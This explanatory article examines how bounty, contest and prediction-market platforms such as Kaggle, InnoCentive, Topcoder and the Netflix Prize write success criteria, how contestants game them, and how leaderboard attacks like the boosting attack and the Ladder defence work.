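# What bounty and crowdsourcing platforms learned about gaming and vague success criteria

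## How contests, bounties and prediction markets pay for results

Online contests, bug bounties and prediction markets pay strangers for a result instead of hiring people to work toward one. A sponsor posts a task, publishes a condition called the success criterion, and pays whoever meets it. Anyone eligible may try, and a person, team or AI agent that competes for the payment is a contestant. Sponsors like this arrangement because they pay no prize for failed attempts and can reach people they would not have known to hire. But they usually know little about who did the work or how, so they rely heavily on the criterion and on whoever checks it.

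### Five kinds of platform

Kaggle, which Google owns, hosts machine learning contests. A company or research group provides data and prize money, and contestants build models that predict something missing from the data, such as which patients will return to hospital. A program compares the predictions with correct answers that contestants cannot see, and ranks the entries. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the hidden answers. Prizes depend on a private leaderboard, which uses another part. Winners receive the money after the deadline, once the organizers have reviewed their work. Some sponsors add their own conditions. ARC Prize (2025), which runs a contest on Kaggle to encourage progress toward general AI, required teams to publish their code before receiving official scores on its private test set.

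In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products, usually through an intermediary such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The sponsor lists which systems are in scope and roughly what it pays for each level of severity. Each report goes through triage, a first check of whether it is real, new, in scope and serious, and the sponsor then sets the reward. There is no deadline or ranking, so sponsors decide payment report by report. HackerOne (2026) counted $89.1 million in payouts between July 2025 and June 2026, in a dataset with 92,194 valid reports. Most reports to a given sponsor may earn nothing. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, reports that Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions, or about 19%, to the public program it opened in December 2017.

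Topcoder runs contests among its members to produce software and algorithms, which it sells to companies, nonprofits and government agencies. Automated tests judge the algorithm contests, reviewers score the larger client projects, and Topcoder awards prizes by final ranking. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) studied 774 of the short contests, held between 2005 and 2007. Competitors were grouped into rooms of roughly 15 to 20 people and had 75 minutes to solve a set of problems for cash. Topcoder had about half a million members when the paper was written and has since passed a million.

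InnoCentive, now owned by the British firm Wazoku, began in 2000 as a marketplace for research problems. A company or agency (the "seeker") describes a problem and sets an award in advance, from $5,000 to $1 million according to WIPO's *Open Innovation*. Outside "solvers" submit written solutions or prototypes, the seeker usually judges them, and the winner receives the award after passing identity checks. Wazoku (2025) reports more than 2,500 solved challenges and $60 million in awards over 25 years, with a success rate of 80%, but these are the company's own figures, from a press release that does not define "solved".

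In a prediction market, which has no single sponsor, traders buy and sell contracts on whether something will happen, and the losers' money pays the winners. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a trader pays 40 cents for a "yes" contract and receives $1 if the event happens, so the price implies a 40% chance. Contracts pay out once an oracle, which may be a person, a committee, a data feed or a vote, supplies the official answer, but traders can sell earlier at the market price.

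Estimates of prediction market trading volume differ widely by source. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) put July trading on the two leading platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, at $53 billion, while DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* (2026) gives $19 billion for the same month. Pew Research Center counts each contract at its $1 face value, so a contract bought for five cents adds a full dollar to the total, which probably explains much of the gap. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reported about $142 billion for Kalshi alone in the third quarter, nearly half of it in parlays, which are bets that pay only if several outcomes all come true.

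In a prediction market, the closest equivalent to a sponsor is someone who wants the forecast. Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that the asset manager Franklin Templeton takes no positions on events but uses market prices in its investment views. It gets the information without posting a task or wording the contract. Kalshi's betting business is much larger than such uses, with sports and combination contracts making up about 85% of its volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, and financial and economic contracts less than 1%.

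### The steps of a paid contest

The five are different but follow the same steps. Someone writes the criterion. Contestants enter by accepting the terms, then submit something such as a file of predictions, a bug report or a trade. A program, a reviewer or an oracle checks the submission against the criterion. Payment follows, and a contestant who thinks the check was wrong can appeal if the rules allow it.

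Entering an InnoCentive challenge may require signing a Challenge Agreement. According to InnoCentive's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this agreement settles whether the sponsor will own the solution and may exclude some categories of people. In the platform's traditional design and prototype challenges, the sponsor owes an award only if a submission meets every criterion, while its brainstorming challenges guarantee at least one winner. Winners then go through verification, which can involve photo identification and, if exclusive rights are transferred, an affidavit that the winner pays to have notarized. InnoCentive's *Solver Verification and Award Information* gives a target of 30 days from verification to payment, with the caveat that Wazoku depends on the sponsor to pay on time.

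The order of the steps also determines who is at risk while work is being checked. A solver has to reveal an idea before the sponsor can judge it, and the sponsor could then use it without paying. InnoCentive addresses this risk with a legal rule that passes the rights to the sponsor when the solver accepts the award, as WIPO describes. *Telecoms Market Intelligence*, the terms of a small Innocentive challenge with a $500 award pool that Wazoku judges itself, adds a deadline. If Wazoku does not name winners within 45 days, it loses the right to use everything except the winning solutions. ARC Prize's rule puts contestants at risk because they publish their work before learning their official score.

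Intermediaries have a financial stake in whether sponsors accept a solution. In an example that InnoCentive's chief executive gave in Xconomy's *InnoCentive Raises $6.5 Million for Innovation Network* (2008), the company earned $15,000 on a challenge that found no solution and $35,000 on one that did. The difference gives the company a reason to help sponsors write solvable problems, but also a reason to want them to accept the submissions they receive.

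### Why the criterion is a stand-in

A sponsor rarely wants the thing the criterion describes. A hospital that runs a Kaggle contest wants a model that works on next year's patients, but the contest scores models on last year's. A bug bounty sponsor wants a safer product but pays for valid reports, and someone else has to fix the flaws. Sponsors can therefore get what they pay for without getting what they want, even when nobody misbehaves. HackerOne found that the backlog of valid reports awaiting a fix grew 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though companies were fixing critical flaws much faster.

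Economists' best-known description of this gap is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen because a score that tracks quality well among entries made by people trying to do good work may not do so once money depends on it. People then look for any way to score well, and the old correlation may not hold for the entries they find.

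Writing a better criterion can only partly close the gap, for reasons explained by the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can foresee every case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some qualities are also plain to both parties but impossible to prove to an outsider. For example, a sponsor may see that a design is clumsy but have no test for clumsiness that a judge could apply. Because some cases will always be left open, it matters who decides them. In the telecoms challenge, Wazoku does, since a winning solution has to meet all the requirements "as solely determined by Wazoku." The clause protects the sponsor against entries that fit the wording but miss the purpose, and it leaves contestants relying on Wazoku's good faith.

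The third idea concerns effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong pay for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part. Suppose a worker splits effort between a part the employer can measure, *t*₁, and a part the employer cannot, *t*₂, and that effort is equally tiring wherever it goes. The employer pays a bonus of α per unit of the measured part. The worker then chooses the split that maximizes

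$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where *C* is the cost of total effort. An hour moved from the unmeasured part to the measured part costs the worker nothing extra and earns α. So any bonus above zero, however small, pulls all the effort across. With a flat wage the worker has no reason to favor either part and may as well split the time as the employer asks. If the employer needs both parts, and the worker will put in some effort without a bonus, the flat wage can beat every bonus scheme. Real jobs are less stark, because the two kinds of effort are rarely perfect substitutes and people care about doing good work.

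The result implies that weaker incentives would help, but a contest platform that pays only according to the criterion has mostly given up that remedy. Its remaining options are to measure more of what the sponsor wants or to make the shortcut less profitable.

### When gaming pays

Gaming means meeting the success criterion in a way that does not give the sponsor what the criterion stood for. Take a task that pays $1,000. Doing it honestly costs the contestant $600 in time and computing, and a shortcut that passes the check costs $50. Write *W* for the payment, *H* for the cost of honest work, *G* for the cost of gaming, *q* for the chance that someone catches the shortcut and refuses payment, and *F* for whatever the contestant then loses on top. A contestant who cares only about money will game when

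$$(1-q)W - qF - G > W - H$$

which rearranges to

$$q < \frac{H-G}{W+F}$$

With no penalty, the right-hand side is 550/1,000, so gaming pays better whenever the chance of detection is below 55%. A $500 fine changes it to 550/1,500, which lowers the threshold to about 37%. Platforms' safeguards change different terms.

| Safeguard | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Tighter criterion, or test data that contestants never see | Raises *G*, because passing takes more of the real work |
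| Triage, code review, inspection of winning entries | Raises *q* |
| Bond (money posted with a claim and lost if it fails), ban, loss of rating | Raises *F* |
| Identity checks | Protect *F*, which shrinks if a banned contestant can return under a new name |
| Clear instructions, good data, starter code | Lower *H* |

Raising *q* is often the expensive choice. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a single critical finding takes 30 hours on average. Raising *W* also lowers the detection threshold, since a caught contestant has more to lose, but this assumes that honest work always wins the money, and in a contest it doesn't. If an honest entry wins only 80% of the time, and the shortcut still passes whenever nobody catches it, honest work earns $200 on average instead of $400, and the threshold without a fine rises from 55% to 75%. Crowded contests could have a similar effect.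 Boudreau and colleagues found that most Topcoder contestants performed worse as the number of rivals grew, while the most skilled performed better. The study measured performance, not gaming, but the lower odds that discourage effort also make a shortcut more attractive by comparison.

The inequality also assumes that the contestant could do the honest work. Many cannot, or would not do it for the money offered. Their alternative to gaming is to stay out and earn nothing, so gaming pays at any detection rate below 95%, or 63% with the $500 fine. An entry fee deters these people because they can avoid it by staying out. It does not affect the choice between honest work and gaming, since it adds the same amount to *H* and *G*.

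### Gaming, cheating and honest disagreement

Sponsors who feel shortchanged tend to call everything cheating, but gaming, cheating and disagreements over vague rules need different remedies. Suppose a sponsor offers $1,000 for a program that reads the total correctly from 95% of a set of test invoices. One contestant games the criterion by noticing that all the invoices come from four suppliers and writing a program that handles only those four layouts. The program meets the criterion and breaks no rule, but it is useless to a sponsor with hundreds of suppliers. Another contestant cheats by obtaining the answer file, which the rules forbid, and copying the totals from it. A third builds a good program that reports totals before tax, while the sponsor meant totals after tax and never said so. In this case neither the contestant nor the sponsor has done anything wrong; they disagree about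 a vague rule.

Detection and penalties work best against cheating, because a broken rule gives the sponsor grounds to refuse payment, but they may do nothing against gaming. A sponsor who has promised to pay for 95% can know exactly what the first contestant did and still owe the $1,000, in which case *q* is zero. The sponsor has to rewrite the criterion for next time or reserve some discretion from the start. The boundary between gaming and cheating moves as platforms learn. Once the rules forbid programs tailored to particular suppliers, submitting one becomes cheating.

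When a contestant and a checker honestly disagree about what a rule meant, they need a way to settle it, and harsh penalties make the disagreement worse. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of honest work and also fines those contestants $500, honest work in the example earns $325 on average instead of $400, and the detection rate needed to deter gaming rises from 37% to about 42%. At a fine of $7,000, honest contestants only break even on average, so they have no financial reason to enter. Vaguer rules lead to more of these wrongful rejections.

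## Writing a success criterion: InnoCentive and Topcoder

### From a laboratory's need to a posted challenge

InnoCentive tries to remove vagueness before anyone starts work. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, described how this worked in the platform's early years, when most sponsors were research laboratories that had already failed to solve the problem themselves. The sponsor's scientists and InnoCentive's program managers wrote a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the requirements, the deadline and the prize. The managers helped the scientists explain the problem to people in other fields and choose the size of the award. Anyone could register and read an abstract, but contestants had to accept confidentiality and ownership terms before seeing the rest.

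The requirements also specified what counted as proof. Some challenges required a written proposal, and others required physical evidence, such as a chemical sample or experimental data. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) lists two challenges about making an acrylic acid polymer. One offered $15,000 for a written proposal, and the other offered $60,000 for a method that the contestant had carried out. A sponsor who accepts a written proposal pays less but risks the idea failing in the laboratory.

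Their list also summarizes each problem in one line, and some of these are much easier to check than others. One sponsor wanted a material that absorbs 50 to 100 times its weight in very salty conditions, which a technician can test with a scale. Another wanted an additive with "greener" properties, and dozens wanted an "efficient" way to make some molecule. Sponsors could define such words in the full statement, for example by setting a minimum yield or a maximum number of steps.

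InnoCentive screened the submissions and forwarded those that met the requirements. The sponsor's scientists judged them without knowing who had written them, and could reward one, several or none. The sponsor took ownership on payment, after InnoCentive had confirmed that the winner's employer had no claim to the idea. Lakhani and colleagues report two cases in which the employer refused to give up its rights.

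### What stops a sponsor from taking the idea

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that in any market for information, a buyer might read an idea and then use it without paying. InnoCentive's early contracts addressed this risk by giving the sponsor only a temporary license to evaluate submissions. A sponsor that rejected a submission gave up all rights to use the information in it, and InnoCentive could audit the output of the sponsor's laboratories to check that it complied.

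The audit right probably deterred blatant copying, but it would be hard to use in a close case. Many sponsors had worked on the same problem for years, so they could plausibly claim they had thought of the idea first. An audit can show that a laboratory uses a method more easily than it can show where the method came from.

Today the protection depends on the type of challenge. Under Innocentive's *Theoretical IP Challenge Template*, the sponsor keeps no rights to ideas it does not reward. Wazoku's *Challenge Agreement*, a 2025 contract for prize challenges, gives contestants much less protection. They grant the sponsor a permanent, worldwide license to use their ideas as soon as they submit them. As in the telecoms challenge, a sponsor that names no winners in time loses the license, here after 75 days. But a sponsor that names one winner on time can keep using the losing entries for free.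 The contestants still own their ideas and can sell them elsewhere, though a buyer who wants exclusive rights will be harder to find.

The same contract gives the sponsor "absolute and sole discretion" over whether to make an award, and states that meeting the requirements does not guarantee one. Sponsors have honest reasons to want this, since a solution may meet every listed requirement and still cost too much to manufacture, infringe a patent or depend on an ingredient that the sponsor's customers would reject. The contract also allows partial payment, so the two sides can settle when a solution does part of the job. But the sponsor does not have to explain its decision, so a contestant cannot tell whether it had a good reason or changed its mind.

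### What 166 problems reveal

Jeppesen and Lakhani's study covers 166 problems that 26 firms posted between June 2001 and January 2005, with an average award of about $30,000. More than 14,000 people opened at least one full problem statement, and 993 submitted something. The sponsors declared 49 problems (29.5%) solved and rewarded 75 submissions. This is a good result for problems that the firms' own laboratories had failed to solve, but only about one in 22 submissions won an award.

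To find out who won, the researchers surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and received 320 usable replies. Contestants rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7. Entrants are not a random sample, so the researchers first modeled who would submit a solution and then who would win. Each step away from the contestant's own field raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%, a small effect that was only weakly significant. Lakhani and colleagues describe a firm that had consulted leading toxicologists about a puzzling finding in a drug study. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field.

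Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that women were more likely to win, but this result rests on few people, since only nine of the 59 winners were women. Among the 993 people who submitted something, about 8% of the women won, compared with 6% of the men. Winners also reported spending more time on their solutions, an average of 112 hours compared with 33 for the others.

The researchers did not measure how clear the problem statements were, so the study offers little evidence on how to word one. The closest evidence is that firms that had posted more problems before were somewhat more likely to get the next one solved, though the result could easily be chance (p = 0.096). Lakhani and colleagues suggest that scientists learn over time to select or describe problems better. But selecting and describing problems are different skills, and a firm that only learned to post easier problems would produce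 the same pattern.

The solve rate is also hard to interpret because "solved" means that the sponsor paid. A problem could go unsolved because it was too hard, because the statement misled people or because the sponsor was fussy, and it could be solved because the sponsor had asked for very little. Sponsors paid for solutions to five of the seven biology problems and none of the 11 biochemistry problems. But three of the biology problems offered $5,000 just for suggesting five biological targets for treating a condition such as obesity. That is much easier than making a new molecule, and it is little evidence that any of the targets will lead to a drug.

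Some indirect evidence supports writing problems so that outsiders can understand them. The problems that attracted people with a wider range of scientific interests were more likely to be solved, even after accounting for the number of submissions. A proper test would be to post two versions of the same problem to similar groups of contestants and compare what the sponsor received from each.

### Topcoder's specifications and scorecards

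Software is often harder to specify than a molecule, because clients may not know what they want a program to do until they have used one. Topcoder dealt with this by cutting projects into pieces small enough to describe. *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2012) reports that Topcoder had run more than 10,000 contests for over 200 clients by 2012. Contests for clients lasted several days or weeks, with prize pools from $500 to more than $50,000.

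On a large project, one contest might produce the detailed requirements and another the overall architecture. Further contests covered the design and code of each component, and a later one covered the assembly of the parts. The winning entry in one contest became the specification for the next, so reviewers could compare code with a design document instead of guessing what the client had in mind. The weakness is that an error in one winning entry carries over into later contests. If the design leaves out a feature the client needs, a programmer who follows the design exactly will win the prize for a component that lacks the feature.

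Changing the requirements during a contest also wastes work. Suppose a client decides halfway through that its program must work on phones. Contestants who have already built a desktop version met the original requirements, but the client no longer wants their work. The organizer can extend the deadline, pay for the old version or start again, and each choice leaves someone worse off. Small contests limit the damage because less work depends on any one specification.

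After the deadline, several reviewers (traditionally three) separately score each entry on a scorecard, a list of weighted questions. Contestants can then read their reviews and appeal individual answers. The reviewers respond and correct the score if they agree. Topcoder replaced its old review software in November 2025 but kept the scorecards and appeals. After the contest, anyone whose entry passed can also download the other entries and their reviews to check whether the reviewers treated everyone alike.

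Suppose a Topcoder client wants code that its own staff can maintain. Three reviewers who rate maintainability from 1 to 10 might give the same program a 4, a 7 and a 9, and the contestant would find it hard to prove that the 4 is wrong. The scorecard could instead include the question "Does every public function have a comment describing its inputs and outputs?" Reviewers can answer yes or no by looking at the code, and a contestant who loses points can appeal by pointing to the comment.

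But the question covers only a small part of maintainability. A program written as one enormous function passes with a single comment. So does one whose comments are out of date or just repeat the function names. Topcoder could add questions about the length of functions and the accuracy of comments, but the second would require the judgment that the yes-or-no question was supposed to avoid. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the effect of one harsh or careless reviewer, but if the question is too narrow, all three will give the same unhelpful answer.

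Small items can also decide who gets paid. If a question is worth six points and one of three reviewers answers no, the contestant's average falls by two points. In a close contest that may decide first place, so contestants have good reason to appeal over details that the client would never notice.

Topcoder had trouble getting reviewers to interpret scorecard questions in the same way. In *Scorecards and Bug Hunts* (2016), the company acknowledged inconsistencies and published common instructions for reviewers and for copilots, the experienced members who run contests for clients. Members had long argued about the section on grammatical errors, which some wanted to remove. Later that year, the company compared a new draft scorecard with its existing ones on past contests. It also tried a more open-ended scorecard that members had suggested. According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2016), the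 open-ended version could cause more problems in review and appeals, so the company chose its own draft. The company was testing its own design, but the result is what one would expect if contestants find it easier to dispute an opinion than a fact.

AI now does some of Topcoder's reviewing. The *AI Reviewers Member Help Guide* explains that entries that fail an AI review do not go on to human reviewers by default, though a reviewer who thinks the AI was wrong can ask the copilot to unlock the entry. The *AI-Only Review Mode Member Help Guide* describes contests with no human reviewers, in which AI reviewers have 24 hours to score the entries, contestants can comment on the answers, and an approval phase follows. This makes reviewing much cheaper, but the AI still works from a scorecard, with the same gaps between the questions and what the client wants. Without human reviewers, the approval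 phase is the main chance to notice that a high-scoring entry is useless to the client.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix went further than Topcoder and reduced its criterion to one number. In October 2006 it offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Contestants received about 100 million past ratings, from one to five stars, and had to predict others that Netflix kept hidden. The measure was the root mean squared error,

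$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2}$$

where *p* is the predicted rating, *r* is the real one and *n* is the number of ratings. As in Kaggle's contests, the public leaderboard used one set of hidden ratings and the prize depended on another, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 on the second set, so the target was 0.8572, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

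Teams improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, but the last 1.5 percentage points took over a year more. The leading teams got there by merging with each other and blending the predictions of hundreds of models. In July 2009, two of these merged teams finished with the same score. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reported that BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 24 minutes earlier. Netflix paid the prize, and nobody could reasonably dispute the result.

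But Netflix did not use the winning system. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on recommendations at Netflix, gave the company's reasons in a blog post, *Netflix Recommendations* (2012). In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012), they wrote that Netflix had tested some of the new methods offline, but the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort needed" to put them into use. They said the company had also shifted its focus to other ways of personalizing its service.

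Netflix did get useful methods from the contest, contrary to the common story that it wasted a million dollars. Amatriain and Basilico also explained that Netflix had adopted two methods from the team that won a smaller progress prize in 2007. Its engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings, 50 times as many as in the contest, and to incorporate new ratings as they came in. Methods from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix in 2015. Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, told Fortune that Netflix had gotten much more than its money's worth. Hastings had an obvious interest in saying so, but the early methods do seem to have been a bargain, even though Netflix paid the most for the final improvement and did not use it.

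The criterion left out several things that mattered to Netflix. It put no limit on the cost of running a system, so teams had no reason to stop adding models. It also measured the error in predicted ratings, although Netflix mainly needed to decide which films to show first. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. A system that predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1 has an error of 0.45, while one that predicts 4, 3 and 2 has an error of 1. Only the second system puts the customer's favorite film at the top.

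Netflix's needs also changed during the contest. It began streaming films in 2007, and could then learn from what people watched and when they stopped, instead of relying on their DVD ratings. Changing the target would have been unfair to teams that had already spent months on it. Netflix kept the rules fixed, so contestants could trust the prize, but by the end it was paying for a solution to a problem that had become less important.

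### Cheap tests and expert judgment

An automatic test is easy to repeat, which matters when there are many entries. Netflix received more than 44,000 valid submissions and could score each one with almost no effort. The InnoCentive problems in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study drew about ten submissions each, few enough for the sponsor's scientists to read. Those scientists could reject a proposal for a reason nobody had thought to write down, while the Netflix program could only calculate an error. This discretion meant that InnoCentive's contestants had to trust the sponsor, whereas Netflix's could check the rule themselves.

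Many sponsors combine the two by using an inexpensive test to choose a few entries for closer examination. Netflix could have used prediction error to pick ten finalists, then tried each system on a sample of real customers. The trials would have measured something much closer to what Netflix wanted, but they would have been slow and expensive, and teams would have needed to know in advance how Netflix would weigh the results. An entry that fails the first test also never reaches the experts, so this approach can eliminate an unusual but excellent solution. Topcoder lets reviewers ask to unlock a rejected entry, which helps if someone looks at the rejected entries.

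Expert judgment costs a sponsor more than the experts' time, because contestants have to allow for the chance that the sponsor will refuse to pay. If a contestant thinks they have a 50% chance of meeting the requirements for a $25,000 award, and meeting them guarantees payment, the attempt is worth $12,500 before costs. If the sponsor rejects one in five solutions that meet the requirements, the attempt is worth $10,000, and the sponsor would have to raise the award to $31,250 to make up the difference. A sponsor with a record of paying promptly can offer less than a new sponsor without one.

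Combining an exact test with judgment does not always prevent disputes. In 1714, as Jeppesen and Lakhani recount, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to a specified accuracy. The law allowed any method, which was fortunate because Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, thought that only astronomy could work. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with an accurate timekeeper. But the law also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea," and let a board decide what this meant. Harrison's watch was well within the accuracy limit on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The board thought this might have been luck and wanted a second trial, which the watch also passed. Parliament then added conditions. Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only if other people could make copies. The board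 had a point, since a watch that only one man could build was of little use to a navy. Harrison, who felt that he had already met the terms, received the first half in 1765 and a further £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

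## Repeated scoring and leaderboard overfitting on Kaggle

### The public and private split

Every score that Netflix published gave the teams a little information about its hidden ratings, and Kaggle's public leaderboard has the same problem. Kaggle splits its holdout set, the test data whose answers it keeps secret, between the public and private leaderboards, usually at random. Contestants get all the questions together and have to answer every one without knowing which leaderboard it counts toward. Kaggle reveals the private scores only after the deadline.

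The private part guards against adaptive overfitting, which happens when contestants use earlier scores on the same data to guide later entries, inflating the later scores. Suppose a contestant builds 20 versions of a model, all of them 80% accurate, and keeps the one with the highest public score. If the versions make unrelated mistakes and there are 1,000 public labels, the best one will score about 82% by luck alone. On the private labels, it will score about 80%.

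Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit each day and rounds the scores it reports. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied how well these measures protect the public leaderboard, at a time when Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places. The public ranking does not decide who wins the prize money, but contestants use it to choose what to work on next, and a high position may impress an employer. Many benchmarks outside Kaggle have only one test set, so the problems of a public leaderboard can affect their final results.

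### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt described a way to climb the public leaderboard without looking at the data. They called it the boosting attack, after a family of methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. In a contest with yes-or-no labels, it can work as follows:

1. Fill *k* files with random answers, submit each one and write down its score.
2. Keep every file that scores above half. In every file that scores below half, reverse all the answers, so that a file that was 49% right becomes 51% right.
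3. For each question, take a majority vote of the files, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the files that score below half. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt published code for the version that reverses them instead, so every submission contributes something.

The size of the effect follows from basic statistics. A random file gets about half of the *n* public labels right, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2 labels. Its average distance from exactly half, in either direction, is about 0.4√*n* labels. After step 2 all of these differences point the same way, so any single answer in a file is right with probability

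$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 4,000 public labels, this is 50.6%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. But the contestant has *k* such votes on every question. The number of correct votes averages *kp*, with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2, and the majority is right whenever more than *k*/2 votes are correct. The average exceeds *k*/2 by 0.4*k*/√*n*, which is 0.8√(*k*/*n*) standard deviations. The expected public accuracy is therefore

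$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below *x* standard deviations above its average. With 700 submissions and 4,000 labels, this gives about 63%. A contestant who discards the low-scoring files instead of reversing them keeps only half the votes and reaches about 59%.

The same file is still only 50% right on the private labels, because the scores never depended on those labels and the votes on them are still random. Blum and Hardt simulated a version of the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the public score. The public score kept improving as they added submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about half. The contestant does not need to know which labels are public.

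Daily limits slow the attack, since 700 submissions at five a day would take 140 days. But one team in the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest, made 671 submissions, and a contestant with several accounts could go faster. Rounding scores to five decimals hardly helps, because the attack works as long as each reported score is within about 1/√*n* of the real one, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels. If Kaggle rounded scores that coarsely, honest contestants would learn little from them.

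A bigger test set works better. With 100,000 public labels, the same 700 submissions would reach only about 53%.

### Reading the labels from the score

Some scoring formulas reveal much more about the hidden answers than accuracy does. Contests that ask for probabilities often use log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to each correct answer. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

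A contestant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of correct answers produces a different score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two questions and three possible answers to each. Depending on which answer is correct, the first question adds 2, 1 or about 0.7 to the total, and the second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the reported average is 3, the total is 6. Only 2 and 4 add up to 6, so the contestant knows both answers.

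Whitehill used leaderboard scores to work out the test labels, without training a model, in a Kaggle contest with a $100,000 prize. Contestants had to sort cervical scans into three categories, and in the first stage the leaderboard score covered all 512 test images. With each submission, Whitehill worked out the labels of up to six images by checking up to 729 possible combinations against the reported score. Images not yet reached got a probability of one third for each category. After 98 rounds, which would take about 20 days at the limit of five a day, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a reported loss of 0.00000. The entry ranked fourth out of 848, behind others with the same perfect score.

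Coarser rounding would have helped, because more label combinations would have produced the same score. Even with Kaggle's precise scores, Whitehill could not find probabilities that would give each of the 2,187 possible label combinations for seven images a different score. But an attacker can test fewer images at a time, so rounding only increases the number of submissions needed. Whitehill also showed in simulation that a similar attack works when the score covers a fixed part of the test set unknown to the contestant.

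The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill fell to 225th. That was still surprisingly high for someone who had answered three quarters of the questions with "one third each," and it happened because the final test set included the 512 images whose labels Whitehill already knew. Whitehill recommends basing the final ranking only on examples that never affected a reported score.

### The Ladder

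Blum and Hardt proposed a different way to run the public leaderboard, which they called the Ladder. The organizer publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, η. In full, the procedure is:

1. Choose η, and set the contestant's best error so far to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error on the public labels.
3. If this is lower than the best error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best.
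4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of 0.01, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Error on the public labels | Error shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.23 |

If the second submission doesn't beat the first by the required margin, the contestant never learns whether it was slightly better or much worse. This defeats the boosting attack, which depends on knowing which random files scored above half. Once one random file scores unusually well, few others will beat it by the margin, and the contestant doesn't learn how the rest scored.

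To compare the Ladder with ordinary scoring, Blum and Hardt defined the leaderboard error. At each point in the contest, they took the gap between the published best score and the true error of the best submission so far, meaning the error it would have on unlimited new data of the same kind. The leaderboard error is the largest such gap. Leaving out constant factors, the boosting attack can push it to at least the first of these values under ordinary scoring, while under the Ladder it stays below the second, whatever the contestant does:

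$$\text{Ordinary scoring: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 labels, going from 40 submissions to 4,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about 11%.

The proof relies on the contestant learning little from the leaderboard. For any given strategy, the next submission can depend only on what the leaderboard has shown so far. Under the Ladder, the shown error changes at most about 1/η times, so a list of its new values and when they appeared describes the whole history. This limits the number of possible histories, and therefore the number of files the strategy could produce. A large enough test set will score all of them accurately at once. A smaller margin η allows finer scores but also more histories, and the bound comes from choosing the η that best balances the two.

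Because the Ladder's error bound depends on a cube root, halving it takes about eight times as much test data. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can do better than √(log *k*/*n*), a limit at which four times as much data would be enough. The Ladder's guarantee also assumes one account per contestant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

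An organizer may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version without that setting. It compares the new submission with the previous best, question by question, and calculates the standard deviation, *s*, of the differences in their errors. The organizer publishes the new score if it is better by more than *s*/√*n*. If two entries give different answers to 5% of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the margin is about 0.35 percentage points. If they differ on only 0.5%, it falls to about 0.11 points. The shrinking margin suits the late stages of a contest, when teams make small changes to models that are already good. Blum and Hardt acknowledged that the test is a rule of thumb, since the statistics behind it assume that the contestant has not learned from earlier scores.

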